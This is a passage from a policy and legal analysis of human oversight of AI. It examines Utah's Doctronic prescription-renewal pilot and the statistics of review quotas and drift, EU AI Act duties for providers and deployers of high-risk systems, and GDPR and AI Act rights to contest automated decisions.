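But the 97% agreement rate comes from a procedure in which only disputed renewals went to a second doctor, who could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. Nobody reported how often a second doctor would have objected to a renewal that the first had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the reviewer might have had no way to know.

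The agreement lists agreement rates among its benchmarks but does not say how high they must be before the next phase begins. Utah did set minimum rates for a similar pilot by Legion, a company that renews psychiatric prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% on the next 1,000 (at most nine). Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short of the first minimum if the state counted agreement the same way for both companies.

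### The dispute over suspending the pilot

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended in a letter that the state suspend the pilot immediately. The 11 members who signed it objected that they had heard of the agreement only after the system was live. They also rejected the idea that renewals are routine paperwork, since a doctor who renews a prescription should reconsider the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without these checks, they wrote, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

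The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the pilot was safe because a doctor still reviewed every renewal. They added that Doctronic would have to demonstrate consistent safety before prior review ended, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This is a good answer to the claim that patients were in danger in April, but it does not address the board's worry about what happens once doctors stop approving each renewal. The promise to enforce benchmarks is also hard to assess because the agreement sets no values for them.

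The state's May memorandum has a similar weakness. The office considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full medical record before renewing a drug. The pharmacy database shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, but it does not reliably show laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a note that a specialist has stopped the drug. The office nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record why any patients declined. One of its arguments was that doctors were already reviewing every renewal, but they do so only in the first phase.

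Its other arguments are stronger. A covering doctor often approves a queue of refill requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most US states can extend some prescriptions from dispensing history alone. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Patients can also be harmed by running out of medicine. Compared with the care many patients get now, an AI renewal with occasional checks may look acceptable. The memorandum notes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and can at least talk to them in person.

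Physicians outside the board also opposed the planned reduction. In a letter of 25 June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued that agreement rates alone do not show that a system can safely work independently. It wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups worse than others. The *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) from Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become intermittent instead of continuous. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk.

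By July, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. But seven months after launch, doctors were still reviewing every renewal in advance. By then, the state had set up a joint working group with the medical board. The agreement runs for 12 months from its signing in October 2025, so the first phase had taken up more than nine of them. The pilot could continue past October 2026 only with the one extension the agreement allows. Meanwhile, the wider programme grew. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed four companies with pilots in October: Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

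### What a clean record can show

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious errors. The system may still make serious errors that are too rare to have appeared yet. If it makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly use the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5% as an upper bound on the error rate. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 250 reviews, the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%.

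The same formula gives the chance that an error will turn up during review. If an error occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases on average, the chance that it appears at least once in 250 cases is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁰, or about 22%. There is therefore about a 78% chance that such an error will not appear in the first phase.

| Cases reviewed | Upper 95% bound on the rate of serious errors, if reviewers find none | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 error appears at least once |
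|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.5% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% |

Early reviews are by far the most informative, which is the statistical reason to concentrate effort at the start. The first 250 reviews lower the bound from 100% to 1.2%, and the next 1,000 lower it by only about one percentage point. That smaller reduction still matters if many people use the system. Across 100,000 renewals, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 serious errors, and a rate of 0.24% would mean 240.

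The row for five cases shows why it matters whether Utah sets one review quota for all patients or one for each drug class. If 2% of the first 250 patients took a blood thinner, doctors would review about five blood thinner renewals. Five renewals without a serious error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 45%. A quota for each class would have given far more information about the riskiest drugs, but it would have required many more reviews.

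Monthly sampling is even less effective at catching rare errors. Suppose the system renewed 2,000 prescriptions a month. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals would affect about two patients a month, and a sample of 5% to 10% would have only a 10% to 18% chance of including one. Sampling 10% each month would have a 91% chance of including at least one over a year, but by then about 24 patients would have received a faulty renewal.

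All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, 250 clean reviews support a bound of 2.4% instead of 1.2%. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the early ones. People who volunteer to try an AI prescription service in its first months may be healthier or more comfortable with technology than those who come later, and the state acknowledges in its memorandum that it does not know how the service's users select themselves.

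### Why a count is not enough

Even a perfect score on the first 1,250 patients would show only how accurate the system was when they used it. Its accuracy can change afterwards, even if nobody alters the software. Engineers call this performance drift. It can happen when doctors adopt new guidelines, a drug is found to interact with another, or a pharmacy database changes how it records doses. In a school, teachers may change how they prepare pupils for a test, or pupils may learn what kind of essay gets a high score from the scoring engine.

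Companies also change the software. In its proposal, Doctronic promises to train the AI on clinical outcomes and update its guidelines regularly. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found many escalations overly cautious. That could help patients who now wait for a doctor unnecessarily. But it would also change the threshold that the early reviews had tested, and the AI would approve some renewals that the old version would have sent to a doctor.

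The list of drugs may grow as well. Doctronic excluded all injectable drugs for safety reasons, but it hopes to add some, such as the GLP-1 drugs used for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Mello warned of this kind of scope creep, in which a company extends a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. A thousand good renewals of blood pressure tablets are little evidence that the system would handle injections safely.

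A doctor who has approved hundreds of sensible renewals in a row may start to skim, and the American College of Physicians raised automation bias as a concern about the pilot. A rising agreement rate may therefore mean either that the AI has improved or that the doctor is checking less carefully.

A better plan would reduce review at different speeds for different risks. Utah's May memorandum moved in this direction after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected to certain drugs. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list, and the state later reported that one drug had been removed. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before every refill, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a doctor's review twice a year after that. Those checks depend on the patient's risk and continue no matter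 how many earlier patients did well.

### What should bring back full review

The Doctronic agreement names no event that would return the system to prior review. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, and it can ask Doctronic for a plan if the company breaches its obligations. Officials could presumably also order more review, but they would have to decide that while the system was running and patients relied on it. The EU's AI Act requires continued monitoring of high-risk systems, but an institution still has to decide what finding would make it act, which is easier to do before launch.

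A single serious injury, or a near miss that could have caused one, should restore prior review, at least for the drug or task involved. If the upper bound on the rate was 0.3% before the injury, staff now know that the true rate is not zero, but they do not yet know whether the cause affects one patient or hundreds.

The count should also restart after a substantial software update, or when the system is used for a new group of patients or a new type of drug, or when the records it reads change. A hospital could first run the new version silently beside the old one and review only the cases where they disagree, which takes much less time than reviewing every case. In education, a new essay question is a similar change, because the engine has never scored answers to it.

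Gradual decline is harder to catch, since disagreement rates vary by chance. Suppose doctors normally disagree with 3% of renewals and review 100 a month. Six or more disagreements, at least double the usual number, would occur by chance about one month in twelve. If the true rate had doubled to 6%, a threshold of six would detect it in a given month only 56% of the time. After one bad month, it is therefore sensible to draw a larger sample at once, and to restore full review if that sample confirms the problem. An institution that reviews very few cases cannot tell a real decline from chance variation.

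A sudden fall in disagreements also deserves attention, because reviewers may have stopped reading carefully. An institution can check by slipping in test cases with known errors. If reviewers approve them, their agreement with the AI is no longer good evidence of its accuracy. Bringing back full review would not help much unless the institution first gave these tired reviewers fewer cases, more time or better information.

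## What does the EU AI Act require of those who build and use high-risk AI?

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for anyone who sells or uses high-risk AI in the EU, including hospitals and schools, whereas Utah's safeguards come from an agreement between one state and one company. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act came into force in August 2024, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

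### Two routes into the high-risk class

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. Annex I to the Act covers products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices and diagnostic tests. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, AI is high-risk on this basis only if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product also needs an assessment by an outside body before sale.

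For medical devices, that outside body is a "notified body", an organisation approved by national authorities to check products. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, notes that medical device law requires this check for the vast majority of AI devices, including software that reads scans or supports clinical decisions. Some low-risk devices, which manufacturers may certify themselves, fall outside the high-risk class.

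The 2026 amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A feature that organizes a scanner's appointment list would probably be excluded, but one that sets the radiation dose would not. The change makes little difference to the maker of lung nodule software, because that software is itself a medical device.

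Annex III lists uses of AI, whatever product they come in. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the amended text, gives four uses in education:

- deciding who gets access or admission to an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access
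- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests

In health, Annex III covers systems that triage emergency patients, decide who is eligible for public health services, or assess risks and set prices for health insurance. It does not list diagnosis, so diagnostic software is normally high-risk only through Annex I. An emergency triage system could fall under both annexes. Its provider would then follow the assessment procedure in medical device law. The amending regulation has no equivalent rule for which starting date applies, so a cautious provider would work to the earlier one.

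### The exemption for minor tasks

A system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision. Article 6(3) allows this exception for four kinds of task: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and preparing for an assessment. Detecting departures qualifies only if the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.

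Software that sorts scanned answer sheets by question before examiners mark them would probably qualify as preparation. Software that suggests a mark before the teacher has read the essay is much harder to exempt, since the suggestion may influence the mark even if the teacher finally decides it. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about an individual. A tool that recommends a school track from a pupil's past results and behaviour would therefore stay high-risk. Makers of medical devices cannot use the exemption either, because it applies only to systems listed in Annex III.

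The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasoning before selling the system, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasoning to national authorities if they ask. Article 6 gives schools no right to see this reasoning, but a school would be wise to make disclosure a condition of purchase. Otherwise, if the provider wrongly exempts a grading tool, the school may never learn that it should have appointed overseers and told its pupils about the tool.

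### What the provider must build in

The European Commission's *Article 14* page contains the Act's central rule on human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must address the risks of normal use and of misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the maker of nodule software could program it to hide its marks until the radiologist has finished a first reading, or could tell hospitals to have radiologists read each scan before switching the marks on. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

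Whatever measures the provider chooses, it must supply the system in a way that gives overseers five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Ability | Radiologist using nodule software | Examiner using essay-scoring software |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Knows that its makers tested it on few people with scarred lungs, and notices if marks suddenly become rare | Knows that it handles unusual essay structures badly, and notices if average scores jump |
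| Stay aware of automation bias | Remembers that an unmarked scan may still contain a nodule | Remembers that seeing the machine's score may pull their own towards it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether a number beside a mark is a size or a probability of cancer | Knows what a low confidence value means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Dismisses a false mark or reports a missed nodule | Replaces the score |
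| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Switches it off, so that scans go through ordinary reading | Pauses scoring, so that essays go to human markers |

Article 14 requires that overseers can do these things, but it does not specify how many outputs they must check or whether they must do so before the outputs take effect. A provider could therefore design a system for overseers to review every essay beforehand, or to monitor it with spot checks, and argue that either is proportionate. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 does not require this for a cancer diagnosis or a failing grade.

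### What the hospital or school must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists separate duties for deployers, who must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Poland's employment advisers had little training and heavy workloads, so they would probably not have met this standard.

Suppose a public hospital uses software to detect nodules. It names the radiologists who will oversee the software, trains them and gives them enough time to do the job. After the hospital replaces a scanner, the radiologists notice that the software has begun to miss small nodules. Once the hospital has reason to think that the software may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the software. It must also, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national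 market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. If the hospital identifies a serious incident, it must report the incident immediately, first to the provider.

The hospital must also keep the software's automatic logs, to the extent it controls them, for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The hospital would have a hard time defending six months as suitable for lung screening, because a patient might learn of a missed nodule only at a scan a year later, when the record of what the software marked could be gone.

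A state school that uses software to score final-year essays also needs competent overseers. As far as it controls the input data, it must make sure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative. Using poor scans of handwritten essays could breach that duty. As a public authority, the school must also check that the system is in the EU database, and must not use it if it isn't.

The school must tell pupils when it uses a high-risk AI system to make, or help make, decisions about them. The hospital has no such duty to its patients, because this part of Article 26 covers only Annex III systems. In *The EU AI Act* (2026), a compliance guide for hospitals, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues write that hospitals must inform patients who interact with an AI system. That would cover someone using a hospital chatbot, but a patient whose scan the software reads does not interact with it.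 The Act therefore does not guarantee that patient notice, although the patients on US hospital advisory councils strongly favoured it. Any right the pupil has to an explanation or a review depends separately on Article 86 and data protection law.

Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared for their obligations. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

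One training duty already applies to every organisation that provides or uses AI, but the 2026 amendments weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Now they need only take measures to help staff develop this literacy, and need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendments did not change Article 26, which will still require overseers to be competent once it applies.

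### The provider's monitoring plan

*Article 72*, published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources. A provider can compare results from many hospitals, whereas each hospital sees only its own patients. The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. A device maker can build these checks into the monitoring that device law already requires, as long as the protection is equivalent.

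Suppose the nodule software misses slightly more nodules after an update to a widely used scanner. One hospital might attribute two extra misses to chance, but a provider with data from fifty hospitals could see the pattern. This works only if the hospitals find their misses and report them. If overseers approve nearly everything, the provider will receive reassuring data even if the system is inaccurate.

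Neither Article 26 nor Article 72 requires closer monitoring in the first weeks, a minimum number of reviewed cases, or an error rate that would bring back full review. The duty to suspend a risky system is firmer than anything in Utah's agreement with Doctronic. But the hospital still has to decide how many misses give it "reason to consider" that the system is risky. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, so providers will have more freedom to choose their own thresholds or set none.

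### When the duties begin

Under the original Act, the Annex III duties would have started in August 2026 and the Annex I duties a year later. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the Commission proposed a delay. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), members approved the amendments on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments took effect on 27 July.

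| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI literacy duty (weaker since 27 July 2026) |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission decides which duties it can limit where device law gives equal protection |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III uses, such as grading, admission and emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for Annex I products, such as medical devices |
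| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

Article 72 has no practical effect yet, even though the amendments did not postpone the chapter it is in. It applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply yet.

If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant starting date, the high-risk duties do not apply to that type and model, including copies sold later, unless its design changes significantly. For example, if a company first sells a nodule detector in June 2028, a private hospital could buy the same model in 2031, and neither the company nor the hospital would have to meet those duties.

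For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, this exception is temporary. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. A state school with old grading software would have to appoint competent overseers by then, while a private school with the same product might never have to. Whether a public hospital counts as a public authority may depend on its legal status in its own country.

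The exception could also discourage providers from improving old systems, because substantially redesigning a system to make it more accurate brings it under the full set of duties. The effect will depend largely on what regulators treat as a significant change, especially for AI that its makers retrain regularly.

### The dispute over medical devices

While legislators were negotiating the delay, they also argued about whether these duties should apply to medical devices. Products in Section A of the Act's Annex I must meet the high-risk requirements directly. For products in Section B, the Act leaves most requirements to sector-specific laws, and Articles 14, 26 and 72 do not apply directly. In March 2026 the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices and diagnostic tests from Section A to Section B.

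In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, Olbrechts (2026) argued for the move on behalf of MedTech Europe, the device industry's association. Device law already requires the maker of AI software that detects cancer in tissue samples to prove that the software works and to monitor it after sale. Olbrechts saw no safety benefit in assessing the AI separately, because the risks to patients come from the device as a whole. Under this approach, device law would take over the Act's requirements, including human oversight, and the notified bodies that know medical devices would check everything at once.

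Three legal scholars argued the opposite in *Medical AI at Risk*, which the health advocacy group Health Action International published in March 2026. They warned that the safeguards would depend on future legislation and standards with no guaranteed date or content, while hospitals were already using the systems. They also argued that device law is poorly suited to problems such as biased training data and unequal results between groups of patients. Because device law focuses on manufacturers, they argued, hospitals would have no comparable duty to monitor AI or train the staff who use it.

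The industry's complaint about duplication is partly justified, since manufacturers must document compliance with two sets of requirements. But the Act's requirements are assessed as part of the assessment under device law, not separately, and manufacturers can combine the monitoring plans. Olbrechts conceded that the move could create a period of legal uncertainty and that not all notified bodies had the necessary AI expertise. He wanted device law to reflect the relevant chapter of the Act, but did not explain how rules aimed at manufacturers would bind hospitals. This is the most serious gap in the industry's proposal for human oversight, because the overseers work in hospitals.

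Opponents of the move largely won in the political agreement of 7 May 2026, which kept medical devices in Section A and moved only machinery to Section B. In return, industry got a way to reduce overlap. The Commission can limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where device law offers equal or better protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. It could use this power to relax the provider's duty to design for oversight (Article 14), but not a hospital's duties (Article 26) or the provider's duty to monitor (Article 72).

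The dispute may resume before these requirements apply. Taylor Wessing reports that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI and give the AI Act only a limited role. If legislators adopt it before August 2028, hospitals could lose their Article 26 duties before those duties take effect.

### Awareness of bias, but no test of oversight

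Even where the duties apply in full, the Act does not say how well an overseer must perform. The clearest example is its treatment of automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but it requires only that providers enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. A radiologist could know about this bias and still accept a wrong result at the end of a long shift.

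Laux and Ruschemeier also think that the Act gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, where workload and office culture can make it worse. A software company cannot, for example, shorten a hospital's queue of scans. Article 26 partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to use trained and supported overseers, although it does not mention bias.

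The duty is also hard to enforce. To show that bias caused an error, a regulator would need to know what the overseer would have decided without the AI, and often what the right decision was. Later tests may confirm that a scan showed cancer, but no test can settle whether an essay deserved 14 or 16 out of 20, and two good examiners might disagree.

The loose wording is defensible because automation bias has many interacting causes, researchers still disagree about them, and a numerical test written into the law could soon be out of date. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore suggest putting the detail in technical standards that refer to current research and hold both providers and deployers accountable. They also raise the possibility of regulating the bias itself as a risk, instead of only requiring awareness of it.

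*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check compliance. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether the overseer has had training, whether someone has warned them about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. A checklist is easy to apply, but an organisation could pass even if its overseers missed most errors. In an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and made the right corrections.

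In a made-up example, radiologists review 200 software outputs, of which 20 are wrong. They correct 12 of those but also replace 18 of the 180 correct outputs with wrong ones. The department could pass a checklist because it has trained its staff and has a working stop button, yet its oversight has increased the number of wrong results from 20 to 26. A test of oversight must therefore count needless overrides as well as missed errors. It should also weigh them by severity, because a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary repeat scan.

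The example also shows why a precise estimate requires many more cases with known answers. Correcting 12 of 20 errors is a success rate of 60%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. Staff who know they are being tested may also check more carefully than usual, so hidden test cases in normal work would give better evidence. Langer and colleagues add that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff.

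Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives unclear results. That would spare small companies some of the cost, but a poor checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It would be safer to require empirical tests wherever a missed error could cause serious harm, and to rely on checklists for the rest. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards of some kind, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

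### The unfinished standards and guidelines

The missing detail may come from European technical standards. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them, and its *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects. Providers do not have to follow these standards, but the Commission's *Scope and objectives* page says those that do will benefit from a "presumption of conformity". Regulators will start by assuming that these providers meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A weak standard on oversight could therefore protect providers whose overseers catch few errors.

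The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a publication date of 7 August 2026 and a deadline of 7 October for public comments (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the draft contains requirements and guidance for all sectors and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. Hospitals and schools that only use AI are not its main audience, although Laux and Ruschemeier wanted standards to hold deployers accountable too.

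The Commission is also late with its guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission published drafts only in May, including *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026). Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised final versions by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, but national authorities are likely to use them as a starting point when a provider claims that its grading tool is exempt.

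Hospitals and schools may eventually get their own guidance, because the 2026 amendments added Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Those guidelines could explain what competence and support overseers need and how to test their work. The amendments set no deadline for the guidelines on Article 26.

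## When does a person have a legal right to challenge an AI-based decision?

The oversight duties in the AI Act apply to the companies and institutions that build or use a system. A student who thinks her essay deserved a better mark cannot use Article 14 to get it changed. She needs a legal right to contest the mark, and the strongest such right in the EU comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It lets people contest some decisions made entirely by a machine, but it offers much less when a person also takes part in the decision, as in nearly all medical diagnoses.

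### Decisions that a machine takes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of their personal data, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An exam mark that decides a university place would very probably count as significant, but a score on a practice quiz would not. The Court of Justice of the EU treats the article as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects.

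The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In guidelines from 2018, Europe's data protection authorities explain that the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data, including anything the person has added.

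A state school would more likely rely on a national law than on a contract. Article 22 requires such a law to contain suitable safeguards but does not list them. The GDPR's preamble suggests that they should include the same rights, but it only guides interpretation. A student's right to contest an AI-generated mark may therefore differ between member states.

The rules for health data are stricter. A solely automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. So a private clinic could not rely on its contract with the patient alone to justify fully automated diagnosis.

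### When a score counts as the decision

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice had to determine who makes the decision when one company produces a score and another acts on it. A woman in Germany was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave the lender information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about its data and methods, it told her the score and outlined how it calculated such scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions.

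The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the agency would owe people no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender would be unable to explain a score it had not calculated.

AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an analysis from a Dutch research programme, reads the SCHUFA judgment as extending Article 22 to partly automated decisions in which the automated part plays a determining role. If a school copies a contractor's machine scores into its records, it could hardly argue that the clerk made the decision. This is less certain when one hospital both runs the software and employs the doctor who relies on it, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations. The hospital can explain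 both steps, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller.

The Court also set no figure for how much reliance is too much. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. A similar statistic would be weaker evidence in a hospital, where radiologists may agree with the software simply because it is usually right.

### What the organisation has to explain

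*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had found the customer not creditworthy. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and lawyers had long disagreed over whether this meant an explanation of the individual result.

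The Court held that the organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, concisely and in a form the person can understand. Handing over an algorithm or a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If an organisation believes that disclosure would reveal its trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

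The Court linked this right to contestation, since people can hardly challenge a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025) make a similar argument in *The Right to Explanation*. They describe an "informational asymmetry" between those who make automated decisions and those affected by them, and doubt that access to raw data helps people who lack the means to interpret it.

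Suppose an explanation shows that adding any 150 words would have raised a student's essay mark by two points. She could write more next time, which would be recourse. She could also contest the mark she already has by arguing that the scoring engine measured length instead of quality.

### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, it applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The right can therefore apply even when a human plays a large part in the decision. AlgoSoc concludes that it can cover systems whose role ranges from advisory to decisive, which fills a considerable gap in the GDPR.

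The deployer must give clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. As in Article 22, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording leaves this judgement to the person, so a school cannot refuse an explanation merely because it thinks the mark did the student no harm.

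Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. A student whose final mark depends on an AI score therefore has the right to ask the school to explain it. A patient generally has no such right over software that reads her scan, because diagnostic software is normally high-risk only under Annex I. She does have the right if an AI system triages her in an emergency department. It is hard to find a principle behind this difference, since a missed tumour can do as much harm as a triage error.

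The wording of Article 86 of the AI Act does not support a reading as broad as the one in Ankolekar (2026). *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* treats the Act as a legal basis for patients to seek explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations, and its opening example is software that assesses a lung nodule.

A school also owes students no explanation under Article 86 if the provider of its AI system uses the exemption for minor tasks, because the system is then not high-risk. AlgoSoc warns that operators could misuse this exemption. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so a student whose essay was marked entirely by a machine would normally rely on the GDPR.

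Article 86 grants only a right to an explanation. It does not require the school to mark the essay again or listen to the student's objections. If the explanation shows that the engine misread her handwriting, any right to a new mark has to come from elsewhere, such as the exam board's appeal rules.

### Complaints, and when the rights begin

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Both patients and students can use it, because it is not limited to the systems listed in Annex III. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but the article does not require it to settle the individual's case or order a new decision. The complaint must also concern a breach, and a single wrong result does not by itself prove one, because even a system that meets every requirement will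 sometimes be wrong.

A complaint under the GDPR offers the individual more, because the data protection authority must look into it and report the outcome, and the person can go to court if the authority does nothing.

Articles 85 and 86 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not change the wording of Article 86. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. A student who invoked Article 86 before then would probably fail. Even after that date, a private school could probably refuse such a request if the exception for older systems covered its grading software.

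People can already use Article 85 for the parts of the Act that are in force. A student could complain, for instance, about software that infers pupils' emotions in class, which the Act has banned in most cases since February 2025.

### How a human reviewer can remove a right

In Ankolekar's opening example, software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being malignant, and the patient asks her radiologist why. Most medical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician usually remains the formal decision-maker. Ankolekar argues that the human oversight meant to protect the patient may therefore weaken her legal claim to an explanation.

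The table compares three ways of producing a final exam mark and a scan report in the EU. It assumes that the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply to the essay system and that the student or patient has explicitly consented to any fully automated decision.

| How the result comes about | The student's rights | The patient's rights |
|---|---|---|
| No human takes part | Explanation, human intervention, a chance to state her view and to contest, all under the GDPR | The same |
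| An examiner or radiologist signs without looking | The same in law, but the student may have to show that the signature meant nothing | The same in law, with the same problem of proof |
| An examiner or radiologist decides afresh, with the AI output as one input | Explanation under Article 86, but no right under Article 22 to contest | No right under Article 22 or Article 86 |

Article 22 should still apply when a human merely signs off on an automated decision. The 2018 guidelines require oversight to be more than a token gesture, and courts have examined whether formal human involvement was meaningful in practice. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, and found that Uber had not shown that its staff's role was more than symbolic.

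A report that an examiner approved without checking, however, carries the same signature as one that was checked carefully. If the student asks whether a machine marked her essay, the school will presumably answer that an examiner approved every mark. The system's records might show that the examiner approved 400 essays in an hour, or one every nine seconds. The AI Act requires the school to keep logs but gives the student no right to see them. She would probably need a regulator or a court to obtain them. The GDPR helps her at that stage because it requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply.

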